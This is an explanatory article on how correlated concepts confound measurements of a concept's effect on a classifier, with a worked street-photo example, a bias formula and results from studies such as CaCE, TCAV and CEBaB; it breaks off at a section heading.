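# Confounding by correlated concepts when measuring how a concept affects a classifier

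## What does it mean for a concept to affect a classifier's output?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or pieces of text, into classes. People who build or audit classifiers often want to know how much one recognisable property of the input, such as a car in a street photo, changes the output. Researchers call such a property a concept, and the average change in output it causes is its concept effect. The obvious way to measure this effect, comparing outputs for inputs with and without the concept, is misleading when the concept tends to occur with others that also change the output. For example, photos with cars may contain more bicycles, and the bicycles may cause the difference in output. Statisticians call this confounding, and they have long dealt with it in medicine and economics.

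### Classifiers, scores and concepts

A typical classifier computes a number for each class, called the classifier score, and outputs the class with the highest score. If X is the input and f is the trained classifier, then f(X) is the score of the class under study. After training, f no longer changes, so the same input always gets the same score.

Suppose that f scores street photos for the class "bicycle". Its input is a grid of pixel values, but an explanation in terms of single pixels would help few people, so we use larger units called concepts. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) count objects such as cars and bicycles as concepts, along with "night time" and brightness above some threshold. In the simplest case, a concept is either present (1) or absent (0). A concept label records this value for one input, and it may come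 from a person, another model or the process that made the data. For example, CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces, has labels for concepts such as smiling, glasses and youth. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) use CelebA to explain a classifier of young faces. They distinguish the concept "young" from the classifier's prediction "young" because classifiers make mistakes, just as f can give a high bicycle score to a photo with no bicycle in it.

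Restaurant reviews are the standard example in text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that predict a short review's overall rating, from one star to five. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. Five crowdworkers labelled each text. One toy review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, so food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. Its overall rating is four stars. In an edited version, the waiter is friendly and the rating is five stars. People gave these ratings, whereas the effect of service on the classifier is the change in its predicted rating between the two versions.

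A concept in text is rarely the same thing as a word. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) remark that a model could probably still work out which politician a news article is about if the name were deleted, because clues to the politician's identity are spread over the whole text.

The presence of a concept in an input also doesn't show that it affects the score. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, describe a bird classifier as an example. Red plumage appears in every picture of a cardinal, so an explanation that cites red plumage looks right each time, even if the bird's crest drives the prediction.

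### Seeing a concept and setting it

Separating the effect of the plumage from that of the crest means asking how the score would change if the plumage were different and the crest stayed the same. This is a question about an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains with a gas grill. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a low flame on a working grill can infer that the gas is low. But suppose the gas is on high and someone sets the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match. The low flame is then no evidence about the gas, which is still on high. The only other change is that the meat comes out rare instead of well done. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone.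 Similarly, in a randomised drug trial, a coin flip determines who takes the drug, replacing the usual influences such as education and insurance.

The notation for this is the do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on T = 1 means looking only at cases where T happens to be 1, while do(T = 1) means setting T to 1 in every case, including those where it would have been 0.

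For a classifier of street photos, seeing a car means selecting the photos that contain one. Those photos will also differ from the rest in other things that go with cars, such as wide roads and parking signs. Setting whether a car is present means adding or removing a car in every photo, whatever else the photo shows. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal. One model names the objects visible in a photo, a second outlines each of them, and a third paints over one outlined object with plausible background. The resulting drop in the score of the originally predicted class is the object's contribution in that photo, provided the edit changed nothing else important.

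### The causal model

Goyal and colleagues put these ideas into a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each describe how one part of a system comes about. With T for the target concept, whose effect is in question, and B for the other concepts, their model has three steps:

- (T, B) = h(U)
- X = g(T, B, N)
- score = f(X)

The function h represents the real-world process that determines which concepts occur, and U represents the chance circumstances that feed into it. Because h determines all the concepts jointly, T and B can be correlated. The function g turns the concepts into an input. For a photo, g covers the scene, the light, the angle and the camera's processing, and N is the remaining noise, independent of U. The classifier is then applied to this input.

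Goyal and colleagues treat a concept as a cause of the image, even though a person finds the concept by looking at the image. They take their justification from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which a writer intends a 7, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the picture. In this model, concepts affect the score only through X. Anyone with access to f can inspect the step from X to the score by running it, but the step from concepts to X usually cannot be inspected, because nobody can write down the process that produces photographs of streets.

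An intervention changes one line. Draw T and B from h as before, throw away the drawn value of T, write in the chosen value, and pass the result to g with B and N as they were. Averaging the scores over many draws, with E for the average, gives the definition:

**Concept effect** = E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(T = 0)]

Goyal and colleagues call this quantity CaCE, for causal concept effect. In the rest of the causal literature it is the average treatment effect, with the concept as treatment and the score as outcome. Without the do-operators the formula becomes something else:

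**Naive difference** = E[f(X) | T = 1] − E[f(X) | T = 0]

Goyal and colleagues define ConExp, short for conditional expectation, as the classifier's average score on inputs that have the concept minus its average score on inputs that lack it. They use it in their experiments as a baseline without any causal correction. It is appealing because it needs only scores and labels for the target concept.

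A concept's effect depends on both f and g. If g is the natural process behind street photos, setting T to 1 produces cars at different sizes and distances, some partly hidden. If g is a program that always pastes the same picture of a car into the same corner, the effect is that of one particular car in one place. The same classifier can therefore have two different car effects, both correct, so a reported effect means little unless the reader knows which process it refers to.

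Some papers define the effect differently. Abraham and colleagues mainly study the effect on a single input, changing one concept while holding the circumstances of the review fixed. An average over many inputs can hide the effect of a concept that raises some scores and lowers others. Feder and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all classes, so if the scores of three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. This sum measures the size of the change but not its direction, which the signed difference for a single class includes.

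### Changing one concept alone

The model assumes that T can change while every other concept stays the same. Goyal and colleagues call this an important assumption and note that it may fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. Rountree and colleagues' test data include several such concepts. In a driving game, each frame has exactly one of the labels left, right and straight, so g cannot produce a frame in which "left" and "straight" are both 1. In their aircraft data, the assumption holds for some pairs of concepts and fails for others. A pursuing plane is in either lead or lag pursuit, and it is either climbing or diving. It can switch from lead to lag while it continues to climb, but it cannot dive while it continues to climb.

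The natural fix is to treat mutually exclusive concepts as one concept with several values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for a model that predicts through concepts, so that when a person switches on "Summer", the other seasons switch off. The concept effect can then be defined by comparing do(season = summer) with do(season = winter). However, this defines the effect of summer only relative to another season.

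A different difficulty arises when the target concept causes another concept. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build artificial job applications in which an applicant's gender influences education and work experience. When they change gender, they let education and work experience change in response before a language model writes the new text. The effect they measure therefore includes any influence gender has through education, whereas the equations of Goyal and colleagues would keep education at the value first drawn. Both choices are valid, but they measure different effects, and an auditor has to decide which effect to measure.

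### Estimating the effect from observed inputs

Often the analyst cannot intervene and has only a set of inputs with their labels and scores. Describing how to estimate a concept's effect from these data requires four more terms, all from the statistics of medicine and the social sciences.

A **confounder** is another concept that affects the score and is associated with T because it causes T or shares a cause with it. In Feder and colleagues' example, the politician an article discusses influences both its adjectives and the rest of its wording, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives partly means comparing politicians. The condition about causes is needed because the traditional test, association with both treatment and outcome, admits some variables that create bias when one controls for them, as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder*.

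**Adjusting** means comparing inputs with and without T at equal values of other variables, and then averaging the differences, each weighted by how common that value is among all inputs. The variables held equal are the adjustment set. With B as the adjustment set, the formula is the sum, over every value b, of

(E[f(X) | T = 1, B = b] − E[f(X) | T = 0, B = b]) × P(B = b).

**Ignorability** is the condition that makes those comparisons fair. Each input has two possible scores, one with the concept and one without, but the data contain only one of them. Ignorability holds if, within each level of the adjustment set, the presence of T is unrelated to these two scores. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) illustrate a failure with doctors who reserve an intensive treatment for high-risk patients, and say that in practice observed data cannot test the assumption.

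**Overlap**, or positivity, requires that both values of T occur at every value of the adjustment set. If every photo with a bicycle also had a car, we could not observe the classifier's score for a bicycle without a car. An analyst with a few yes-or-no labels can look for such gaps by counting the photos with each combination of labels.

Given ignorability and overlap, the adjustment formula gives the concept effect. Stith and colleagues list one more condition, part of which is that the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. For the concept "car", this raises the earlier question of whether the effect depends on which car appears and where it is in the picture.

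### A thousand street photos

An invented example illustrates the definitions. In a collection of 1,000 street photos, cars and bicycles often appear together because busy streets attract both. The classifier's bicycle score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if a bicycle is present, plus 0.2 if a car is present. The car is the target concept T and the bicycle is the other concept B.

| | Car | No car |
|---|---|---|
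| **Bicycle** | 400 photos, score 0.9 | 100 photos, score 0.7 |
| **No bicycle** | 100 photos, score 0.3 | 400 photos, score 0.1 |

The concept effect of a car is the average bicycle score with T set to 1 for every photo, minus the average with T set to 0 for every photo. With T at 1, the 500 photos with a bicycle score 0.9 and the 500 without one score 0.3, for an average of 0.60. With T at 0, the same two groups score 0.7 and 0.1, for an average of 0.40. The effect is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which is the amount that the scoring rule adds for a car.

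Here adjusting for the bicycle gives the same answer without any intervention. The difference between car and no car is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 among photos with a bicycle and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 among photos without one. Each group makes up half of the collection, so the weighted average is also 0.2. Overlap holds because the collection contains photos with all four combinations of car and bicycle. Ignorability holds because, within each group, every photo would get one score with a car and another without one.

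## If the classifier is a fixed function of its input, where does the confounding come from?

In medicine, a confounder can be something that the records do not capture, such as how ill a patient was. With a classifier, there seems to be no such hidden variable. Anyone with access to f can run it as often as they like, it has no noise, and its score depends only on the photo. Anything that influences the score must do so through the pixels, and the analyst has all of them. It therefore seems that a difference in average score between two sets of photos can only come from the photos.

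All of this is correct but incomplete, and Goyal and colleagues agree with part of it. They write that "there is no notion of probability or confounding" when the score of a single given image is explained by its pixels. But they consider explanations that summarise many images much more vulnerable to confounding, and they defined the concept effect to deal with it. The two positions are consistent because the classifier's inputs are pixels, not concepts such as "car".

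### Where the objection fails

Nothing confounds the step from the input to the score, because f is a fixed function of its input. If f gives two photos different scores, some of the pixels that differ between them are responsible. But the concept effect is about cars, and f takes pixels as input, not the concept "car". A photo with a car usually differs from a photo without one in many pixels that do not show the car.

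In the causal model above, h determines which concepts occur, g turns them into a photo, and f turns the photo into a score. Only the last step has to be deterministic and open to inspection. The confounding enters at the first, where a busy street brings both a car and a bicycle into the scene. The bicycle then shows up in the pixels, and f adds 0.6 for it. Two routes therefore connect cars with the score:

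- car → photo → score
- car ← busy street → bicycle → photo → score

The score difference between photos with and without cars includes the effects of both routes, while the concept effect includes only the upper one. The determinism of f guarantees only that the same pixels always get the same score, whichever concept produced them, so it doesn't block the lower route. The score difference therefore comes from the photos, as the objection claims, but not necessarily from the cars.

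Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, assume that a network's predictions are a function of the pixels, but their method still allows unmeasured common causes to link those predictions to human-readable features such as the shape of a bird's wing. They illustrate this with 5,000 simulated black-and-white images of bars, circles and rectangles. A simulated research subject tends to respond to vertical bars and circles. Rectangles don't affect the response, but circles make them more likely to appear. Sani and colleagues trained an image network to predict the response and left circles off the list of candidate features, as an analyst who had never thought of them might. They then ran a causal discovery algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical independence to work out which causal structures could have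 produced the data. The algorithm attributed the association between rectangles and the network's output to an unmeasured common cause rather than to an effect of rectangles.

That answer matches the rule that generated the responses. It is slightly less certain for the network, because the network reached 81% accuracy and may have learned to rely somewhat on rectangles. Only a direct test, such as erasing the rectangles, would reveal this. The example shows that full access to the pixels does not prevent confounding if the analyst's list of concepts is incomplete.

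In an audit, the mistake can lead to a false accusation. In Feder and colleagues' example of articles about politicians, some commentators dislike the politician they write about. A sentiment classifier then predicts negative sentiment more often when the politician is mentioned, so an auditor may conclude that the classifier is politically biased, even if it responds only to the adjectives and would treat an equally harsh article about anyone else the same way.

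### A formula for the bias

The bias of the naive difference is the naive difference minus the concept effect. It has a simple form when the score is a sum, as it is for the street photos. Suppose the score is a + c if T is present + d if B is present. Let q₁ be the share of inputs with T that also have B, and q₀ the share of inputs without T that have B. Then:

- average score of inputs with T = a + c + d × q₁
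- average score of inputs without T = a + d × q₀
- naive difference = c + d × (q₁ − q₀)

Setting T leaves B as it was, so the concept effect is c. Subtracting it leaves

**Bias** = d × (q₁ − q₀),

which is the other concept's effect times the gap in its frequency.

Of the 500 street photos with a car, 400 also have a bicycle, and the average score of all 500 is (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) / 500 = 0.78. Of the 500 photos without a car, 100 have a bicycle, and the average is (100 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.22. The naive difference is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, nearly three times the true effect of 0.20. A bicycle adds 0.6 to the score, and bicycles appear in 80% of the photos with cars but only 20% of the others, a difference of 0.6. By the formula, the bias is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and adding it to the true effect gives 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56.

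A larger collection would not help. A million photos in the same proportions would give 0.56 again, only with more confidence.

Because the bias is a product, it is zero unless the other concept is correlated with the target concept and also affects the score. If the collection had 250 photos of each kind, bicycles would be equally common with and without cars, and the naive difference would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which is correct. If instead the classifier gave every photo a score of 0.1, plus 0.2 if it contained a car, bicycles would not affect the score. The naive difference would then be 0.20 in the original collection too, and would stay the same however often cars and bicycles appeared together.

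The naive difference can be nonzero even when the target concept has no effect on the score. Suppose the classifier adds 0.6 for a bicycle and nothing for a car. The naive difference for cars is then 0.36, all of it bias. Goyal and colleagues open their paper with such a case, in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in a dataset but the bicycle classifier does not rely on cars. Editing the cars out leaves its output virtually unchanged, yet many explanation methods would still name the car as a reason for the classification. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that methods that look for concepts one at a time inside a network's layers can flag a concept as important when the model never used it, because it is correlated with one that the model did use.

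The better a classifier responds to its own class, the larger the error in the naive difference for any concept that tends to occur with that class. For example, a perfect bicycle detector scores 1 for every photo with a bicycle and 0 for every other photo. Cars have no effect on its score, but the naive difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

The bias can also be negative. If the photos came from a town with car-free cycling streets, bicycles might appear in 20% of the photos with cars and 80% of those without. The gap would be −0.6 and the naive difference 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16, so cars would seem to lower the score even though they raise it. With several other concepts, each adding its own amount to the score, the bias is the sum of these products, one for each concept. Some of the products may cancel, so a naive difference can be close to the truth by chance.

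Economists call this omitted-variable bias. For variables that are not just present or absent, the gap in frequency becomes the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the target. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses this version to describe how a math problem's difficulty confounds the effect of using a certain concept to solve it. Difficulty makes both the use of the concept and a correct answer less likely. The two factors are negative, so their product is positive and the concept looks more helpful than it is.

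Real scores are rarely plain sums because, for example, a large car may hide part of a bicycle. If B is still the only confounder, the bias remains a product, but d becomes the average of B's effect when T is present, weighted by the share of inputs without T, and B's effect when T is absent, weighted by the share with T. Suppose a bicycle adds 0.6 in photos without a car and 0.3 in photos with one. Half of the photos have cars, so the average is 0.45 and the bias is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The naive difference is 0.32, but the concept effect is only 0.05 because adding a car now lowers the score of photos with bicycles and raises the score of the rest.

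### Correlation in training and correlation in measurement

The correlation in these calculations is in the photos used to measure the effect. Correlation in the photos used to train the classifier can instead produce a classifier that responds to cars. The car then has a real effect on the score, and a good measurement should show it, even if the people who built the classifier regard it as a defect.

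Goyal and colleagues produced such an effect with images of a single coloured bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and colour was the concept. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, changing a bar's colour did not change the trained classifier's score on average. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the effect of colour was 0.58. The naive difference overestimated the effect in both cases.

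A classifier does not always learn to use a concept that is strongly correlated with the label in its training data. With shares of 90% and 10%, Goyal and colleagues found that a network with enough training data still learned to ignore colour. In another experiment, they pasted an object, such as a dog, into photos of rooms, more often for one type of room than for another. Classifiers tended to ignore the object unless the two types of room were hard to tell apart, so the researchers chose bathrooms and showers. This suggests that a classifier is more likely to use a correlated concept when the intended evidence is hard to use.

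A text classifier may not use a pattern even when it correlates strongly with the correct answers in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) study models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that correlated with the correct answers in the training data. To test whether a model used a pattern, they had a language model rewrite the sentences without it while keeping the relationship between them, and measured the change in the predicted probability. BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same task, used six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence has "always" or "every" and the second has "never" or "no", although the odds of the associated answer were about ten times as high with that pattern as without it (odds ratio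 10.01).

When several patterns occurred in the same text, the rewriting in these tests removed them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. A bound close to zero is therefore good evidence that the model does not use the pattern, but a large change might be partly due to the other patterns.

Ravuru and Srivastava also had a less demanding test, which they used only for screening. They took texts for which the answer associated with the pattern was wrong and checked whether the model gave that answer more often when the pattern was present. A higher rate in these texts can't be due to the model being right, but they note that it could still reflect confounding, since something else in the texts may mislead the model.

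For the street photos, we can vary the two kinds of correlation separately. The table gives the naive difference for two classifiers on two collections of photos. Both classifiers add 0.6 for a bicycle.

| | Measured on photos where cars and bicycles mostly occur together | Measured on photos where they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier adds 0.2 for a car** | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| **Classifier ignores cars** | 0.36 | 0 |

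The right-hand column gives the true effects, so measuring on photos where cars and bicycles are unrelated corrects the estimate. It doesn't change the classifier, and one that adds 0.2 for a car will still do so. Retraining on such photos may produce a classifier whose output doesn't depend on cars, but anyone who then tests it on ordinary street photos with the naive difference will get 0.36 and may conclude that the retraining failed. People often call both the biased estimate and the classifier's dependence on cars "spurious correlation", which makes it easy to apply the remedy for one to the other.

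### When the analyst sets the variable

A deterministic classifier leaves no confounding when the analyst can directly set the variable whose effect is being measured. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue this for programs whose input is a list of separate features, such as the fields of a loan application. They distinguish an object's true features from the values entered into the program. An applicant's real age and the number in the age field normally agree, but an analyst can type any number into the field. Nothing correlated with the applicant's real age influences the typed number, so nothing confounds that number's effect on the output.

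The effect of setting some inputs is therefore easy to compute. We fix those inputs at the chosen values, draw the remaining ones from their joint distribution, run the classifier and average the outputs. The joint distribution must be the one over all cases, not just over those that happen to have the chosen values. The only causal knowledge we need is that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues were responding to a dispute about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a program's output among its input features. A feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who created the widely used software package SHAP, defined the expected output by averaging over the unknown features given the known ones. Janzing and colleagues show what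 can go wrong with this definition, using a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 each occur half the time.

Suppose both inputs are 1. The average output is 0.5. Learning that the second input is 1 reveals that the first is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The second input therefore gets a credit of 0.5 if its value is learned before the first input's and 0 if it is learned after, for an average of 0.25, even though the program never uses it. If the analyst instead sets the second input to 1 and lets the first vary as usual, the expected output stays at 0.5 and the second input gets no credit.

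This analyst doesn't need overlap, because the program can process an input whose first value is 0 and second is 1 even though the data contain no such case. With observed outputs alone, no adjustment could separate the effects of the two inputs.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear functions, in which setting the inputs gave more accurate results than averaging over cases that share the known values. These tests add little to the argument because the answer they treated as correct, each input's coefficient times its distance from the average, is already the effect of setting the input. Someone who preferred the averaging definition would reject that answer too.

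A more serious objection is that changing one field at a time may answer the wrong question. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanation methods that treat features as independent, because a change in one feature may cause a change in another. More education, for example, might also have raised an applicant's income. Changing only the education field leaves income as it was, so the result cannot tell applicants how more education would have changed their score. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their claims to the program as a technical system, not the world outside the computer. An auditor can find out which fields the program uses by setting them, but an applicant deciding whether to go back to school also needs a causal model of education and income.

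If the bicycle classifier were a program with one input field for "car" and another for "bicycle", setting the car field to 1 and then to 0 in all 1,000 cases would give the correct difference of 0.20. But a photo has no car field. Goyal and colleagues point out that we can intervene on pixels just by changing them, but intervening on a concept requires a process that generates images.

Explanations of a single image come closer to this ideal. To find which pixels of a photo are responsible for its score, an analyst can change some of them and run f again, without comparing the photo with any other. Goyal and colleagues make an exception for methods that fill in the changed pixels using a model trained on data. If such a model has learned that bicycles often stand next to cars, it may fill the gap with a bicycle, reintroducing the correlation the analyst had avoided.

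When the change is simple enough, comparing two versions of the same image can also show how a concept affects a classifier. Sani and colleagues cite a study in which researchers compared the same photos of skin lesions before and after violet highlighting. They found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. The lesion was the same in both versions, so its severity could not explain the difference. If they had compared highlighted photos with photos of other patients, they could have mistaken an effect of severity for an effect of highlighting, because doctors may be more likely to highlight suspicious lesions.

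Rountree and colleagues intervene inside the network rather than on the image. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, keeps an existing network fixed and adds two trained parts. An encoder turns the network's internal numbers into one vector, or short list of numbers, for each concept, and an output layer computes the result from these vectors alone. Once the vectors are set to some value, the output depends only on that value and any randomness in the output layer. If that randomness is independent of everything before it, the output that a given set of vectors would produce is independent of the vectors an input actually has. That property is called ignorability. An analyst of observed data has to assume it, but here it holds by construction.

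This measures how much each concept's vector moves the output of the wrapped network, which is useful because a model can recognise concepts without relying on them. In the aircraft task, an earlier design recognised the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy on its two pairs of concepts, but the vectors of the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect on the output. An even spread over all four concepts would give the same figure, since two are present at any time. With CCW-Net the share was 94.5%. Rountree and colleagues state that these results are not claims about inputs, and they leave the process that generates the data to future work. The effects also describe the new output layer, which may work differently from the original network's.

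The effect of the "car" vector can differ from the effect of a car even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers. The one labelled "bicycle" is 1 if there is a bicycle and 0 otherwise, but the one labelled "car" is the average of the car and bicycle labels. An output layer that computes 0.1 + 0.4 × "car" + 0.4 × "bicycle" gives every street photo the same score as before. Changing the "car" number from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.4, with no confounding in that step, but adding a car to the photo still raises it by only 0.2.

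Such mixing occurs in real networks. *ICON decomposition* cites an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively in photos of men. The network's internal directions for the two concepts were nearly the same, and steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair such as moustaches.

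## How large is the error when correlated concepts are ignored?

In the invented street photos, the naive difference is nearly three times the concept effect, but that ratio depends on the numbers chosen for the example. To measure the error for trained classifiers, researchers need to know the true effect, which requires inputs where they can change one concept without changing the others. Three papers from 2019 to 2022 built such inputs from images, template sentences and restaurant reviews. They provide the foundational evidence on this question, and later benchmarks such as LIBERTy use the same approach.

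### Coloured bars

The simplest test uses the coloured bars, each either red or green. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate small network for each mix of colours. Because a program drew the bars, the researchers could redraw each test image in the other colour without changing the bar's position or width. The average difference in the network's score between the two versions is the true effect of colour.

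Orientation is the confounder here, as the bicycle was in the earlier example, and it is also the class that the network has to recognise.

| Share of red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect | Naive difference | Naive difference for a perfect classifier that ignores colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
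| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last column follows from the bias formula. For example, a classifier might give a score of 1 to each of 100 horizontal bars and 0 to each of 100 vertical bars. If 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars are red and the rest are green, then 60 of the 100 red bars and 40 of the 100 green bars are horizontal. The average score is 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green bars, so the naive difference is 0.20, and all of it is bias. The measured value was 0.21.

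In the other three rows, the networks did use colour, yet the naive difference is still within 0.05 of the value for a classifier that ignores it. This is because an accurate classifier gives horizontal bars scores near 1 and vertical bars scores near 0, whatever evidence it relies on. The difference between the average scores for red and green bars therefore measures little more than how often red bars are horizontal, which an analyst could find by counting bars without running the classifier. Reliance on colour can be detected only from bars whose colour is unusual for their orientation, and these make up one image in a hundred when the shares are 99% and 1%.

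The error can also shrink as the correlation gets stronger. It falls from 0.50 with shares of 98% and 2% to 0.42 with shares of 99% and 1%. The naive difference is the true effect plus the error, and it cannot exceed 1, so when the classifier relies more on colour, the true effect grows and the largest possible error shrinks.

### Digits, rooms and faces

Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison on three kinds of more complex images. The first was handwritten digits, coloured so that each digit had its own typical colour with some random variation. They trained a deep network to name the digit and measured the effect as the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. The largest possible effect is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten values by 1.

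When the colours varied least, the true effect was 0.094 and the naive difference was 0.154. When they varied most, the values were 0.058 and 0.118. The error stayed between 0.058 and 0.069 in all seven versions of the data, so it was largest relative to the true effect when the classifier relied least on colour.

The second kind of image was a photo of a bathroom or shower, with the pasted object always at the same size and in the same place. When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13 and the naive difference was 0.23. With shares of 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the naive difference was 0.84. The relative error is smaller here than for the bars, but the result covers only one cut-out object in one position.

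The third kind was photos of faces from CelebA. The classifier had to tell women from men, and the concept was blonde hair. Real photos don't come in pairs that differ only in hair color, so the researchers estimated the reference effect with StarGAN, an image generator that can turn hair blonde. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blonde, the reference effect was 0.05 and the naive difference was 0.15. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the reference effect was 0.52 and the naive difference was 0.75.

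This reference is less reliable than the others. If StarGAN learned from photos in which most blonde people are women, it may make a face slightly more feminine when it changes the hair. The reference would then be too high, and the real error of the naive difference would be larger than these figures.

### What TCAV measures

The experiments compared the naive difference with a more sophisticated method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. An analyst feeds the network images with and without the concept and records the numbers inside one of its layers. A linear classifier then learns a boundary between the two sets, and the direction across this boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a tiny step in that direction would raise the class's score.

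A TCAV score of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that the concept adds 0.76 to the classifier score, so comparing it directly with a true effect of 0.00 would be unfair. But people use TCAV to decide whether a concept matters, and in the bar images with shares of 60% and 40%, the score was 0.76 for a colour that the network ignored. With shares of 90% and 10%, the score was 1.0, although the network still ignored colour. When colour and orientation were unrelated, the score was correctly zero.

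Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation distorts TCAV's results. If red bars are mostly horizontal, a boundary between red and green images also partly separates horizontal from vertical ones, so a step across it toward red raises the classifier's score for "horizontal". Because TCAV counts every increase, however small, a slight tilt of the boundary may be enough to produce a high TCAV score.

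The table compares TCAV with the other estimates. Its last two columns come from the generative model described below the table, and the "true effect" for faces is the StarGAN reference.

| Images and shares with the concept in each class | True effect | Naive difference | TCAV | Two generated images | Real and generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
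| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Faces, 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Faces, 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
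| Faces, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The TCAV score tracks the shares almost exactly but is barely related to the effects. For example, with shares of 99% and 50%, the score is between 0.94 and 0.96 for all three kinds of image, even though the effect on the bar classifier is about twice the effect on the face classifier.

### Estimating the effect with a generative model

Goyal and colleagues proposed to estimate the concept effect with a conditional variational autoencoder. This model has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from the code. Both parts also receive the concept label and the class label. After training the model, they used it in two ways:

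- They drew a random code, had the decoder produce one image with the concept and one without it, and compared the classifier's scores for the two generated images.
- They encoded a real image, decoded it with the opposite concept label, and compared the score of the real image with that of the generated one.

Comparing two generated images gave good estimates, within 0.05 of the truth for the bars, within about 0.06 for the rooms and within 0.09 of the reference for the faces. Comparing a real image with a generated one often gave estimates that were much too low, such as 0.04 instead of 0.39 for one set of bars. Perhaps the code still contained the bar's original colour, so changing the label had little effect on the decoder's output.

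For faces, this second method was within about 0.01 of the reference every time, but the reference came from the same procedure, with StarGAN in place of the autoencoder. The agreement shows that the two generators changed hair in ways that had similar effects on the classifier, but both could be wrong in the same way.

The decoder succeeded with bars, digits and rooms because the only strong correlation the researchers built into these images was between the concept and the class, and they gave the decoder the class label. Each generated pair therefore held the confounder fixed. An analyst with the same labels could have compared red and green bars within each orientation without generating any images, although the 99% to 1% split would have left few bars of the rarer colour. The experiments did not include this adjusted comparison, so they show that ignoring the class leads to large errors,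 but not that correcting for it requires a generative model.

Correlations with unlabelled concepts are harder to handle. Goyal and colleagues warn that their model may learn such a correlation too and, for example, add cars when asked for bicycles. They suggest two checks for data where the true effect is unknown. The first uses the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the coloured digits, the result was 0.152, not far below the maximum of 0.2. The second assigns every image a meaningless label by coin flip, which should have no effect, and the result was 0.003.

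Failing either check would be a bad sign, but the coin-flip check can't detect confounding. A random label is unrelated to every other concept, so by the bias formula even the naive difference would be about zero. A more demanding check would use a concept that is correlated with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore, like the colour of the bars in the 60% and 40% dataset.

### Making a language model forget a concept

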